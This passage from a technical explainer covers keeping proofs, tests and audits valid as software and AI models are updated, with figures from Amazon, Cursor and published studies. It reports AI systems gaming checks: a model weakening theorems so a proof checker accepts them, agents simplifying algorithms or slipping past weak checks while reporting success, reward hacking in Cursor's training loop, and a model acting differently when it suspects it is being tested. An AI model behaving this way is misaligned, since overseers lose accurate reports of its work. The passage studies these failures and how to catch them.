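Amazon keeps proofs up to date for s2n, its open-source code for encrypting internet connections. One of them covers a method for checking that nobody has altered a message in transit. It has three layers, from top to bottom: a mathematical result that the method is secure, the published standard, and the code. The upper proofs need to run again only if the standard changes, which had happened only once since 2002 at the time Amazon's team described the work. Each time the code changes, an automated solver proves again that it does what the standard requires. Engineers can therefore often rewrite the inside of a function without touching the proof, and in one year they had to update it by hand only three times.

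Amazon accepted an incomplete proof to keep the checks fast. Messages can be up to 16 kilobytes, and proving some steps for every length would take too long, so the solver checks those steps only for a selection of lengths that together exercise every branch of the code. The proof also assumes that the code for certain basic operations is correct.

A larger Amazon library, AWS-LC, has similar checks. According to Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024), engineers can't submit a change until all the proofs pass, which takes about 30 minutes. Around 16 of 616 pull requests in 2023 (2.6 percent) needed fixes to the proofs. At that rate, the payment company's 60 daily pull requests would break a proof once or twice a day. The company's rate would probably be higher, because its refund rules change whenever it alters its fees, while encryption code follows precise public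 standards that rarely change.

### Mending broken proofs

A proof can break even when a change is harmless. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) took small programs with proofs written for the proof checker Lean and rewrote the programs without changing what they do. They used Lean to confirm that each rewritten program was equivalent to the original, then checked whether the unmodified original proof still worked.

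When the rewrite moved some code into a separate function, only 4.3 percent of the human-written proofs survived, compared with 13 to 27 percent of the proofs from three specialised AI models. Many of the human-written proofs began by replacing a function's name with its code, which after the rewrite was only a call to another function. But changing a single name repaired 51 of the 54 broken human-written proofs on which Mandiga and Li tried this, and 58 of 85 AI-written ones. The programs with human-written proofs were typically one line long, so proofs about larger programs might take more work to repair.

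In other cases, the change removes something the proof depended on. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a verified garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer uses. After the collector gained support for data that a program can modify, older objects could come to point to newer ones, which broke a fact the original proof relied on. Codex helped repair the proof by proposing intermediate results, editing the files and running the checker.

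AI systems have become much better at this kind of work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) lists a tool from 2020 that proved 19.4 percent of 501 theorems about CompCert, a verified compiler, and one from 2024 that proved 48.3 percent of a smaller set. It finds that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now do better than systems built specifically to write proofs. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that repairs faults in a compiler and updates the affected proofs.

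The proofs can be too long for people to read. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), many Claude Code agents work in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system, and their files run to 1.6 million lines. Most of that is proof, which nobody needs to read as long as the checker accepts it and the final theorem is the right one. An automated job keeps re-checking the proofs and lists the axioms, the statements the theorem assumes. Slow proofs still delay the agents, which must wait for the checker before they can build on a change.

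Someone still has to check that the agent proved the right theorem. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, gave GPT-5.6 twelve broken proofs written for another checker, Isabelle. They tried five ways of organising the repair, three times on each proof, for 180 runs. Isabelle accepted 144 of the results, but in six of them the model had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. In one, it had added the conclusion to the theorem's assumptions, which made the altered theorem trivially true, so Isabelle was right to accept it.

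All six cases occurred when the model could edit the whole file and try several times. When it could return only the body of the proof, it made no such changes and still repaired 29 of 36 proofs, compared with 31 of 36 in the matching whole-file setup. Woodcock and colleagues also compare all the protected text before and after, character by character. The payment company could do the same to stop an agent from "repairing" a proof by weakening the rule about refunds.

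The code may also need protection from changes that make it easier to verify. *Vero* (2026) tested whether agents can build verified software, and found at least five cases in which an agent had replaced an algorithm with one that was easier to reason about. In those cases, the agents proved all 250 required properties when they could change the algorithms, but only 201 when they used the originals. Simpler code is often a sensible choice, but if the specification covers only the code's results, the proof will pass even if the new code is much slower.

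### When every weight changes

Editing the fee function leaves the other functions unchanged, but retraining a neural network can change every weight. Existing methods therefore can't count on any part staying the same, and they reuse other things from the old proof instead.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the ranges of values that pass between a network's layers. A proof about the old network might show that, for every permitted input, the first layer's outputs fall within one range, the second layer's within another, and the final output within safe limits. These ranges work like the contracts in the refund code. After retraining, a verifier checks each layer separately. A layer passes if every input in its old input range still produces an output in its old output range. If all the layers pass, the new network is safe too.

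Cheng and Yan tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car that steered by camera. They retrained its network in small steps and verified four of the resulting versions. Reusing the old ranges took 4 to 38 percent of the original verification time, counting only the slowest check because the checks can run in parallel. They kept the image-processing layers fixed and verified only the layers after them, since the tools of the time could not handle the whole network. If a new layer goes outside its range, the verifier can try a wider one, but in the worst case it has to start again.

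*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the way the old proof divided the problem. Verifiers often can't settle a question about a network all at once, so they split it into cases, such as whether a particular neuron's input is positive or negative. IVAN starts with the splits that helped most on the old network. It still checks every case with the new weights, so unsuitable splits slow verification but can't produce a false proof.

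IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch on image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons, and 3.8 times as fast on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons. In one hard case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The updates to the image classifiers rounded their weights to save memory, and coarser rounding reduced the speed-up. On the simplest classifier, it fell from 4.4 times with 16-bit rounding to two times with 8-bit. These networks are tiny next to large language models, which have billions of weights, and a speed-up of two to four times does little to make up for that difference in size.

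### How much change a proof allows

Sometimes a proof can cover a whole range of future weights. Take a model that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and says yes if the total score is positive and no if negative. Suppose somebody has proved that, for a certain set of inputs, the score is always at least 0.8 away from zero. Each of these inputs has a length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) of at most 2.

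If retraining changes the weights by a vector *u*, the score for an input *x* changes by *u · x*, and

|u · x| ≤ length of u × length of x ≤ 2 × length of u

The answer can't flip while this is below 0.8, so every change with a length below 0.4 is safe. Ugare and colleagues prove a similar limit for reusing a proof when only the last layer of a network changes.

Suppose the developer makes ten updates, each of length 0.05. Every update is well below 0.4, so a check that compares each version with the previous one passes ten times. But if the updates all point the same way, the total change is 0.5, which is more than the proof allows. For example, with a single weight of 0.4 and an input of 2, the score starts at 0.8. Ten reductions of 0.05 bring the weight to −0.1 and the score to −0.2, which changes the answer from yes to no. The guarantee stops applying at the eighth update, when the score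 reaches zero.

The developer should therefore measure each version's distance from the version that was proved. Adding up the sizes of the updates would also be safe, but often too strict, because updates in different directions move the weights less than the sum of their sizes. Ten updates of 0.05 at right angles to one another add up to 0.5 but move the weights by only 0.05 × √10, or about 0.16. If the developer proves a later version, distance is then measured from that version and compared with the new proof's margin.

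Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, build this kind of limit into training. They calculate a permitted range for each weight around its value in a checked model. Any combination of weights within these ranges keeps the required performance on an earlier task. If an update takes a weight out of its range, their method moves it back to the nearest permitted value. The ranges stay fixed, so even a long series of small updates can't move the weights outside them, whatever data or training method the developer uses. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to models that learn by trial and error to choose actions.

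The performance requirement is based on a sample, so it needs a safety margin. With 1,000 independent examples and 99 percent confidence, a standard formula requires the guaranteed accuracy on the sample to be 4.8 percentage points above the target. Depth is a larger problem, because the method calculates how far the outputs could move if every weight took its worst permitted value, and this estimate gets looser with each layer. In a deep network, the permitted ranges for the early layers can become so narrow that those layers hardly learn anything new. In one of the larger experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an image network.

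### What the specification leaves out

The refund proof at the start of this section would not catch the mistake that pays ¥50 instead of ¥5,000, because ¥50 is less than the original charge. The proof is sound, but it establishes only that a refund is no more than the charge, which is part of what customers expect. To catch the mistake, someone would have to think of a second rule, that a full refund equals the charge minus the fee.

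Even careful specifications can have gaps that let faulty code pass. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One encoder passed although it was correct for only one of the settings it was meant to support, and a function that derives encryption keys passed with two parts swapped. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Tests on known examples can expose some of these faults, so proved code still needs testing.

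People also have to approve changes to the specification, since a legitimate new refund policy and an agent's attempt to weaken a rule can look alike. Reviewing these changes is less work than reading all the code, as long as the specification is short and most code changes don't alter it.

The payment company wants its large language model to recognise complaints about fraud, but nobody can state precisely which messages those are. Without that statement, the company can't prove that the model recognises them, however fast verifiers become. It can still prove things about the code around the model, such as that Payout never pays more than the charge, whatever amount the model's answer leads the code to request. That proof still holds when the provider replaces the model. To find out how often the new model mistakes fraud for a faulty product, the company has to test it on real complaints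 and count the errors.

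## How should a long series of model versions be tested?

Counting errors on real examples works well for one version of a model. But Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, or 144 versions in a 30-day month. Each test has a small chance of passing a bad version, so the longer the series, the more likely it is that at least one bad version passes. The versions can also get worse gradually, by too little at each step to fail any single test.

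### Inside Cursor's update loop

Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor makes each new model version. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. It turns the users' reactions into rewards, the scores that the model is trained to increase. It releases the retrained model only if tests show no significant regressions. Cursor works fast because feedback is most useful for training the version that users reacted to. It first used this method on Tab, its autocomplete model, which Cursor says handles more than 400 million requests a day.

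Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's main test, CursorBench, which takes its tasks from real coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. The median task involves 181 changed lines. Other tests check specific behaviours, such as whether the model leaves the code alone when a user only asks a question. Cursor runs CursorBench several times and averages the results, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging reduces the effect of this variation, but the score still depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain.

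Cursor also compared versions on live users. In these trials of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many users took part or how uncertain the figures are.

The loop also led to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developer wanted. Cursor used to discard sessions in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as the command line. Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid requests when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It made edits less and less often until Cursor noticed the trend through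 monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because they notice when their work isn't getting done. That helps only if their annoyance lowers the reward, and in both of these cases Cursor's reward calculation had a gap.

Tests before release can miss such behaviour if a model acts differently when tested. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the company's model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and behaves differently in training than in live use. Cursor runs its tests on a copy of its live system, which gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

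### How many examples one version needs

Suppose the payment company wants to measure how often a model sorts customers' complaints correctly. It takes a random sample of *n* complaints, has people label each with the right category, and counts the model's correct answers. The measured accuracy will differ somewhat from the true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that it is too high by more than a tolerance ε:

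chance ≤ e^(−2nε²)

If the company accepts a chance of at most δ, it can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for *n*:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a tolerance of one percentage point and 99.99 percent reliability, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.0001, so n = 9.21/0.0002, or about 46,000 complaints. At 95 percent reliability, 15,000 would be enough. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of complaints needed.

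The formula holds whatever the model's true accuracy, as long as the examples are independent and represent real use. This makes it conservative, so a team that already knows its model is very accurate can use fewer examples.

A coding benchmark can't easily reach such numbers, because each task involves many steps and perhaps hundreds of lines of code. With 500 tasks, the formula gives a tolerance of almost 10 points at 99.99 percent reliability. A test of that size could probably detect a jump like Composer's on CursorBench, from 44.2 percent for version 1.5 to 61.3 percent for version 2, but five hours of training is likely to make a far smaller difference.

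### Using the same test again

It would be cheaper to label 46,000 complaints once and test every version on them, but the test becomes less reliable each time.

Suppose the company has 32 versions that are all exactly 80 percent accurate, and tests each on the same 1,000 complaints. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 82.6 percent by luck alone, so if the company picks that version, it will wrongly think it has gained about 2.6 points.

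Feedback makes the problem worse. A developer who learns which versions passed can build the next one from them, keeping whatever features happened to suit these 1,000 complaints. After many rounds, the model may do very well on the test but no better than before on new complaints.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that calculates how many examples a planned series of tests needs, and signals when the set has been used too often and needs replacing. If the results stay hidden from the developer, the allowed chance of error can be divided among the versions. With 32 versions, each is allowed an error chance of 0.0001/32, which requires about 63,000 examples.

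If the developer learns whether each version passed, there are 2^32 possible sequences of results, or about 4.3 billion. Each could have led the developer to build a different model, and the test has to be reliable for all of them. The allowed chance of error is therefore divided by 2^32 instead of 32. Because the formula uses a logarithm, the number of examples rises only to 157,000. The same calculation can be extended to Cursor's pace:

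| Versions tested on the same examples | Examples needed if results stay hidden | Examples needed if each pass or fail is revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 63,000 | 157,000 |
| 144 (a month of five-hour updates) | 71,000 | 545,000 |
| 1,752 (a year of them) | 83,000 | 6.1 million |

Doubling the number of versions adds about 3,500 examples if results are hidden, but each version adds that many if results are revealed. Even so, 545,000 examples is far fewer than the roughly 10 million the company would need with a fresh set for each of the 144 versions.

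A company that releases only the versions that pass can't keep the results hidden from the developer, since the release reveals them. In its hidden mode, ease.ml/ci accepts every version and emails the result to someone other than the developer. Another option is to reveal the results but replace the test set as soon as a version passes. The set then needs only 63,000 examples for up to 32 versions, because while it is in use the developer learns only that every version so far has failed. This works well when passing is rare, but if most five-hour updates pass, the company needs a new set several times a day.

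The figures for revealed results may be too pessimistic because they assume a developer who is trying to beat the test, as Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*. Cursor trains on its users' reactions, not on its test results, so its tests probably stay reliable for longer. The number it would need for a month is therefore probably between 71,000 and 545,000, but nobody can say where in that range without knowing how much the results influence later versions.

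A more practical plan is to run a small test on every update and reserve a large, sealed test set for one careful check a month. Twelve monthly checks would need about 88,000 examples, even if the developer learned every result. Versions released between these checks would get only the small test.

New examples also solve the problem of wear, and Cursor regularly updates CursorBench. But scores on the new tasks can't be compared with scores on the old ones. To see a trend, the company has to keep its earlier checkpoints and run them on the new tasks too.

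### Testing where two versions disagree

Before releasing an update, a team usually wants to know whether it is at least as good as the current version. The straightforward way is to measure each version's accuracy to within half a percentage point, so that the difference between them is right to within one point. Renggli and colleagues calculate that doing this for 32 versions takes 267,000 examples if the results are hidden and 642,000 if they are revealed.

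Most of those examples don't affect the measured difference in accuracy. Suppose the two versions give the same answer to 9,000 of 10,000 complaints. They are either both right or both wrong on each of these, so the difference depends entirely on the other 1,000. If the new version is right on 500 of them, the old one on 460, and neither on the remaining 40, the new version is 0.4 percentage points more accurate.

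When two versions disagree on at most 10 percent of cases, the measured difference between them varies much less from sample to sample. Renggli and colleagues calculate that testing then requires only 29,000 examples if the results are hidden and 67,000 if they are revealed. For 144 versions, their formula gives about 32,000 examples with hidden results and 228,000 with revealed ones.

People also have to label only the complaints on which the two versions disagree, which the company can find by running both versions on unlabelled complaints. Renggli and colleagues estimate that each new version then needs 2,188 labels, or three hours of work at five seconds a label. This estimate allows a 1-in-10,000 chance of error for each version, not for the whole series. The work is manageable for a company that updates its model once a day, but at Cursor's pace somebody would have to spend three of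 every five hours labelling, day and night.

Renggli and colleagues tried the method on eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in messages. The organisers had published 5,509 test examples. With a tolerance of two points and 99.8 percent reliability, the straightforward method would have needed more than 44,000 examples, but the published ones were enough for the improved method.

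The savings are smaller for a coding model. Two versions rarely write identical code, so the team has to check whether each version completed the task rather than just compare their answers. The team still needs fewer tasks if both versions tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. But some disagreements are due to chance, because the same version can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

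### Losses too small to fail a test

Perfectly accurate tests would not prevent every decline, because teams often allow a new version to be slightly worse in some respect. Drug regulators similarly approve some drugs that may be worse than an existing one, but by no more than a set amount called the *non-inferiority margin*. If each new drug only has to come close to the previous one, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. Medical statisticians call this *bio-creep*.

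Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether the same could happen to medical software that its maker keeps updating. They judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, and its specificity, the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone. For the payment company, these could be the share of fraud complaints the model recognises and the share of other complaints it doesn't mistake for fraud. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than the margin and at least one improves.

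Suppose sensitivity and specificity both start at 90 percent and the margin is 5 points. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The second raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5, and later updates keep alternating. Each version passes easily when compared with the one before it. But every pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points, so after 20 updates both are down by 12.5 points, to 77.5 percent. At Cursor's pace, that would take just over four days.

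No real series would be this regular, and the developer needn't have bad intentions. Feng and colleagues point out that a company might be making its model simpler or cheaper, or repeatedly fitting it too closely to its training data. As with code that gets worse through a series of reasonable edits, someone has to look further back than the previous version.

### Which version to compare with

In this example, comparing each update with the first version stops the decline at the second update, when both measures are 1.25 points below where they started. But the first version becomes a poor standard once the model has improved. If later versions reach 95 percent, a rule that compares only with the first version would let them fall back to about 90 percent.

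Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far. They also set an error budget, because repeated tests will sometimes approve a bad update by chance. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again after a fixed number of rounds. In their simulations, the budget allowed an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds. Over a month of 144 updates, that would be up to about two bad approvals on average. A budget that never refilled would give a stronger guarantee, but after a while almost no updates would pass.

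They ran each simulation 50 times, with a margin of 5 points. In one, every proposed update was slightly worse overall, as in the example above. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the final level of both measures, which ended up almost equal:

| Approval policy | Steady decline | Ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
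| Keep the first version | 79% | 70% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 72% | 80% |
| Compare with the first version | 78% | 75% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget | 78% | 80% |

Each simple comparison did badly in one of the two simulations, while the stricter policy did well in both. The decline under the last-version policy was about 7 points, smaller than the 12.5 points in the example, because the tests had limited data and only about nine updates passed them in 200 rounds.

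Caution slows improvement when most updates are good. In a third simulation, each proposal was 4 points better on both measures than the version in use. Over 20 rounds, the two measures averaged 79 percent if the policy approved everything, 77 percent if it compared each proposal with the last approved version, and 75 percent if it used the error budget. Feng and colleagues also tested a variant that enlarges the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark, but it did only slightly better in this simulation. Ordinary approvals don't enlarge the budget, because a developer could collect any number of them by switching back and forth between two nearly equal models.

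All these policies require the right answers for recent cases. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer that its developer was checking against diagnoses made up to 30 months later. If the payment company takes two weeks to confirm that a complaint was about fraud, a model updated every five hours will have been replaced many times. The company could still run later versions on the old complaints, but it wouldn't know how well they handle new kinds of fraud.

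### When the complaints themselves change

The error budget also depends on the versions keeping roughly the same relative quality. Feng and colleagues tested this with proposals that were worse on average than the approved version but looked better at certain times. A hospital might see this if one model did better in winter and another in summer. The two measures averaged 69 percent under the error-budget policy and would have averaged 71 percent if the first version had stayed in use. By the end of the simulation, the difference was 14 points.

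The tests had correctly found which version was better in the recent past, but this poorly predicted which would be better in the next round. The policy worked when all the models got better or worse together, because their ranking stayed the same. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using the policy. They also suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automated approvals in between.

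*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes a more flexible system, which learns from results how readily to approve updates and can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The payment company could decline by sending a difficult complaint to a person. In simulations, the system approved updates quickly when conditions were stable and declined to answer more often when performance kept dropping.

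Feng proves that the average loss stays below the loss assigned to declining to answer, plus a chosen margin. The proof assumes a known limit on how much conditions can change between rounds, and a fresh sample of correctly labelled cases in every round. A new type of fraud could suddenly change conditions by more than that limit. If the company declines to answer too often, its staff will face a queue like the one its code reviewers face.

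### What an old version's record says about a new one

Some failures are too rare to find with a test set, so developers rely on a system's record in use. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how long that record would have to be for driverless cars. The death rate for American drivers was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same rate, the chance of driving *m* miles without a death would be e^(−1.09m/100,000,000). That chance falls to 5 percent at 275 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

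Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) also warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that showing such low failure rates may require more failure-free driving than is feasible. At the time, Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 20 million miles. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can gather firm evidence about them over fewer miles.

But a developer is likely to change its software many times over those miles, and the average may not apply to the newest version. Suppose a fleet's earlier versions drove 265 million miles with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and the newest version has driven 5 million miles with twice the injury crash rate of the earlier ones. The overall reduction would fall only from 82 percent to 81.7 percent. The average can also hide a problem in one setting, such as construction zones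 on freeways.

When a model is updated often, each version handles too few requests to rule out very rare faults. If the payment company's model handles a million requests a day, a version that lasts five hours handles about 208,000. Even if the company could confirm that the version got every one right, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the version fails less than about once in 70,000 requests. If the version ran for 30 days without an error, the limit would be about one in 10 million.

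To use the older record as well, the company needs a reason to believe the update made nothing worse. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues combine evidence about an old system with an assessor's confidence that its replacement is better. They note that engineers have long used the failure history of older mechanical systems to assess new ones, but that doing the same with software is harder.

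They also warn against starting with the same beliefs about the new version as about the old one and then updating them as results come in. This shortcut can be too optimistic even if the new version is certainly better. Suppose the old version made either 10 errors or 1 error per 1,000 complaints, and the company considers both equally likely. The new version fixes the most obvious faults. It makes 2 errors per 1,000 if the old rate was 10, and 1 if the old rate was 1, so it is never worse. It then handles 500 complaints without an error.

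If the company starts from its beliefs about the old version, it will now expect about 1.1 errors per 1,000, since a rate of 10 would almost certainly have produced an error by now. If it starts from the correct beliefs about the new version, it will expect about 1.4. The fix turned a high error rate, which would have shown up in 500 complaints, into a lower one that easily might not.

An assessor can rarely specify such beliefs exactly. *Conservative Bayesian inference* instead considers every set of beliefs that fits what the assessor can justify and uses the one that gives the worst result (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). Salako and Muhammad (2025) use this approach in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* to calculate a worst-case chance that software will keep running without failure.

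Confidence based on tests of an old version can run out quickly as updates accumulate. If the company is 95 percent sure that the old version met its target, and 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse, it can be at least 94 percent sure that the new version meets the target. Each further update with 99 percent confidence lowers this minimum by another percentage point, so it reaches zero after 95 updates, or about 20 days at Cursor's pace. With 99.9 percent confidence in each update, the company could still be at least 80 percent sure after a month. The true figure may well be higher, because doubts about different updates can overlap and later updates can repair earlier faults, but the company would need new evidence to show it.

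Developers of driverless cars collect that evidence gradually, using each period of safe driving to justify a larger deployment. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on* (2025) describes work by Bishop and colleagues, who call this "confidence bootstrapping" and offer a way to limit the risk during the process. If a model changes every five hours, a wider release would usually deploy a newer version than the one whose safety record justified the release.

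## How long does an audit of a retrained or replaced model stay valid?

A developer that keeps its old checkpoints can retest them, but a company that rents a model from a provider may be unable to repeat an audit a year later. Yet in New York City, one bias audit of a hiring tool can serve as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured what happens to hosted models over such a period.

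### One test on three dates

In each call, a model read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. Each name signalled a gender and one of six origins. Three of the universities were famous (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua), and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Combining 36 names with the six universities gave 216 profiles, and a model judged each one 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per run.

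Facchini ran the test on September 14 in 2025 and 2026, and again five weeks after the second run, making 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers. The main result is the elite premium, the extra money a model gives to founders from famous universities. Facchini doesn't call the premium unfair, because the law doesn't protect elite education and investors may have good reasons to value it. The premium is useful here because it is large enough for changes to stand out from noise.

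Three of the four models from 2025 were no longer available for the same test a year later. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired its model, and the platform hosting DeepSeek-V3.1 had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used.

### A different pattern under the same name

OpenAI still offered the fourth model, GPT-4.1, under the same dated name, and Facchini sent it the same prompts as before. The elite premium had fallen from 16,950 euros to 12,966. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts, had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37. In 2025 the model had also favoured founders with French names over those with White American names (d = 0.30), but in 2026 it no longer did.

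Both changes are statistically significant if every call counts as a separate observation. But an auditor wants a conclusion about founders in general, and the test used only 36 names to represent them. In a stricter analysis that accounts for this and for testing nine effects at once, no single effect changed reliably. A joint test of all nine still gave p = 0.005, so if nothing had changed, a shift this large in the overall pattern would occur about once in 200 comparisons. An auditor could say with some confidence that the 2025 results no longer described the model, but not which of the nine effects had changed.

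The run five weeks later gives a rough idea of the noise. GPT-4.1's elite premium was 0.38 in that run, so it had changed ten times as much in the year as in the five weeks. Other effects, such as the premium for women, changed about as much in five weeks as in a year. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so he couldn't estimate how much results normally vary between runs.

The cause is also unknown. According to OpenAI's documentation, its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter the output of an unchanged model. Such a change would be version drift, but the answers alone don't show whether OpenAI had instead put a different model behind the name. Facchini's program didn't record in 2025 which model had answered, so the program's code is the only evidence that it was GPT-4.1.

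### What the successors inherited

Facchini compared each of the four models with the one its provider offered in its place in September 2026:

| Provider | Elite premium, old model | Elite premium, successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 (d = 0.37) | €24,987 (d = 0.34) |
| Google | €32,141 (d = 0.42) | €21,051 (d = 0.41) |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 (d = 0.24) | €75,055 (d = 0.77) |
| Mistral | €24,084 (d = 0.23) | €19,691 (d = 0.51) |

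The overall pattern of effects differed in all four pairs. For the elite premium by itself, however, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after the strictest correction. Facchini tested both OpenAI models on the same day. In the other pairs, the tests were a year apart, so the passage of time, as well as the new model, could explain the differences.

Whether a premium grew or shrank can depend on the measure. Mistral's shrank in euros but more than doubled in d, because the new model's amounts varied much less. If a regulator allowed a premium of up to 20,000 euros, OpenAI's result would change from a pass to a fail with the new model and Mistral's from a fail to a pass, though chance could explain either change.

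DeepSeek's new model still favored elite founders, but more through which founders it funded and less through how much it gave them. The gap in funding rates between elite and other founders grew from 7 percentage points to 33, while the gap in the amounts given to those it funded fell from 30,435 euros to 9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

The premium hardly changed direction. It was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch. When Facchini tried six models on six pitches in October 2026, it was statistically reliable in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini therefore distinguishes between a property, which a class of models can share because they learn from similar data, and the evidence for it, which comes from one model. If the provider controls that model, the evidence can go out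 of date even though the property persists. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model decides when an audit goes out of date.

Facchini developed this theory after seeing the results from the first two dates, so those results fit it but don't test it independently. For the October runs, Facchini fixed an analysis plan in advance, but the main analysis departs from it in three ways. All the runs used the same investment task. ChatGPT generated the 36 names, and nobody checked whether people would read them as intended.

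### How much warning providers give

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the documentation and contracts of six companies. For generally available models, the promised notice before retirement ranged from none to six months. OpenAI announced GPT-4.1's shutdown three months ahead instead of the promised six without giving a reason, though its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance. Mistral also gave three months instead of six. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, and the notice periods mostly appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time.

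A provider can also keep accepting requests under a model's name after replacing the model. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It recorded the change in its changelog but not in the model's responses, so a customer who had audited Gemini 3.7 Flash in September would have needed to read the changelog to find out. One person classified the passages with help from a language model, so another reader might have classified some differently.

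### Which updates leave a result intact?

If a model's owner agrees to limits on future updates, an auditor may be able to say in advance which updates would preserve the audit's result. Ajarra and Basu (2026) study this in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, mainly for *statistical parity*, the difference between two groups' approval rates. A lender that approves 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women has a gap of 10 points.

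They respond to a method that Yan and Zhang proposed in 2022, in which the auditor knows what type of model the lender uses. The auditor chooses questions so that any model of that type that gives the same answers must have nearly the same gap. Yan and Zhang call such an audit *manipulation-proof*. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose credit score is at or above some cutoff, and the auditor finds that the lender rejects a score of 649 and approves 650. As long as the lender uses a cutoff and keeps those two answers, the cutoff must be 650 and the gap can't change.

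But the lender can't move its cutoff either. Ajarra and Basu object that the answers to the questions determine so much of the model that keeping them fixed leaves almost no room for updates. The guarantee also fails if the lender switches to another type of model, since a neural network could give the same two answers but treat everyone else differently than the old model did.

Ajarra and Basu start from the planned update instead. The owner tells the auditor which models it might switch to, and the auditor uses a random sample of the current model's decisions to look for candidates with the same gap. The auditor needn't know what type of model made those decisions. In *weak auditing*, the auditor has to find only one suitable replacement. In *strong auditing*, the auditor must find them all, without including any that would change the gap. Both definitions allow a small error in the gap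 and a small chance of failure.

Both kinds of audit are provably possible for any finite set of candidates. For infinite sets, the number of examples that weak auditing needs depends on the SP dimension, a new measure of how complex the permitted updates are with respect to the gap. Strong auditing is impossible if the candidates can produce any pattern of answers on any number of cases.

Even a finite set of candidates can require far too many examples. If the allowed probability of error is divided among N candidates, the formula from the previous section becomes n = ln(N/δ)/(2ε²). For 1,000 candidates, a tolerance of one point and 99.99 percent reliability, it gives about 81,000 examples per group. For the finite set of all possible settings of a model with ten billion 16-bit weights, it gives more than 500 trillion. The formula is pessimistic, but the auditor of a large model would still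 do better with a short list of finished candidates.

The method suits a lender that retrains its own model and discloses its plans honestly, but a customer of a hosted model usually doesn't know what the provider will release next. The guarantee also covers only the property the auditor measured. For example, a new model that approved 20 percent of men and 10 percent of women would keep the gap at 10 points while rejecting most applicants.

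### Comparing the models before and after

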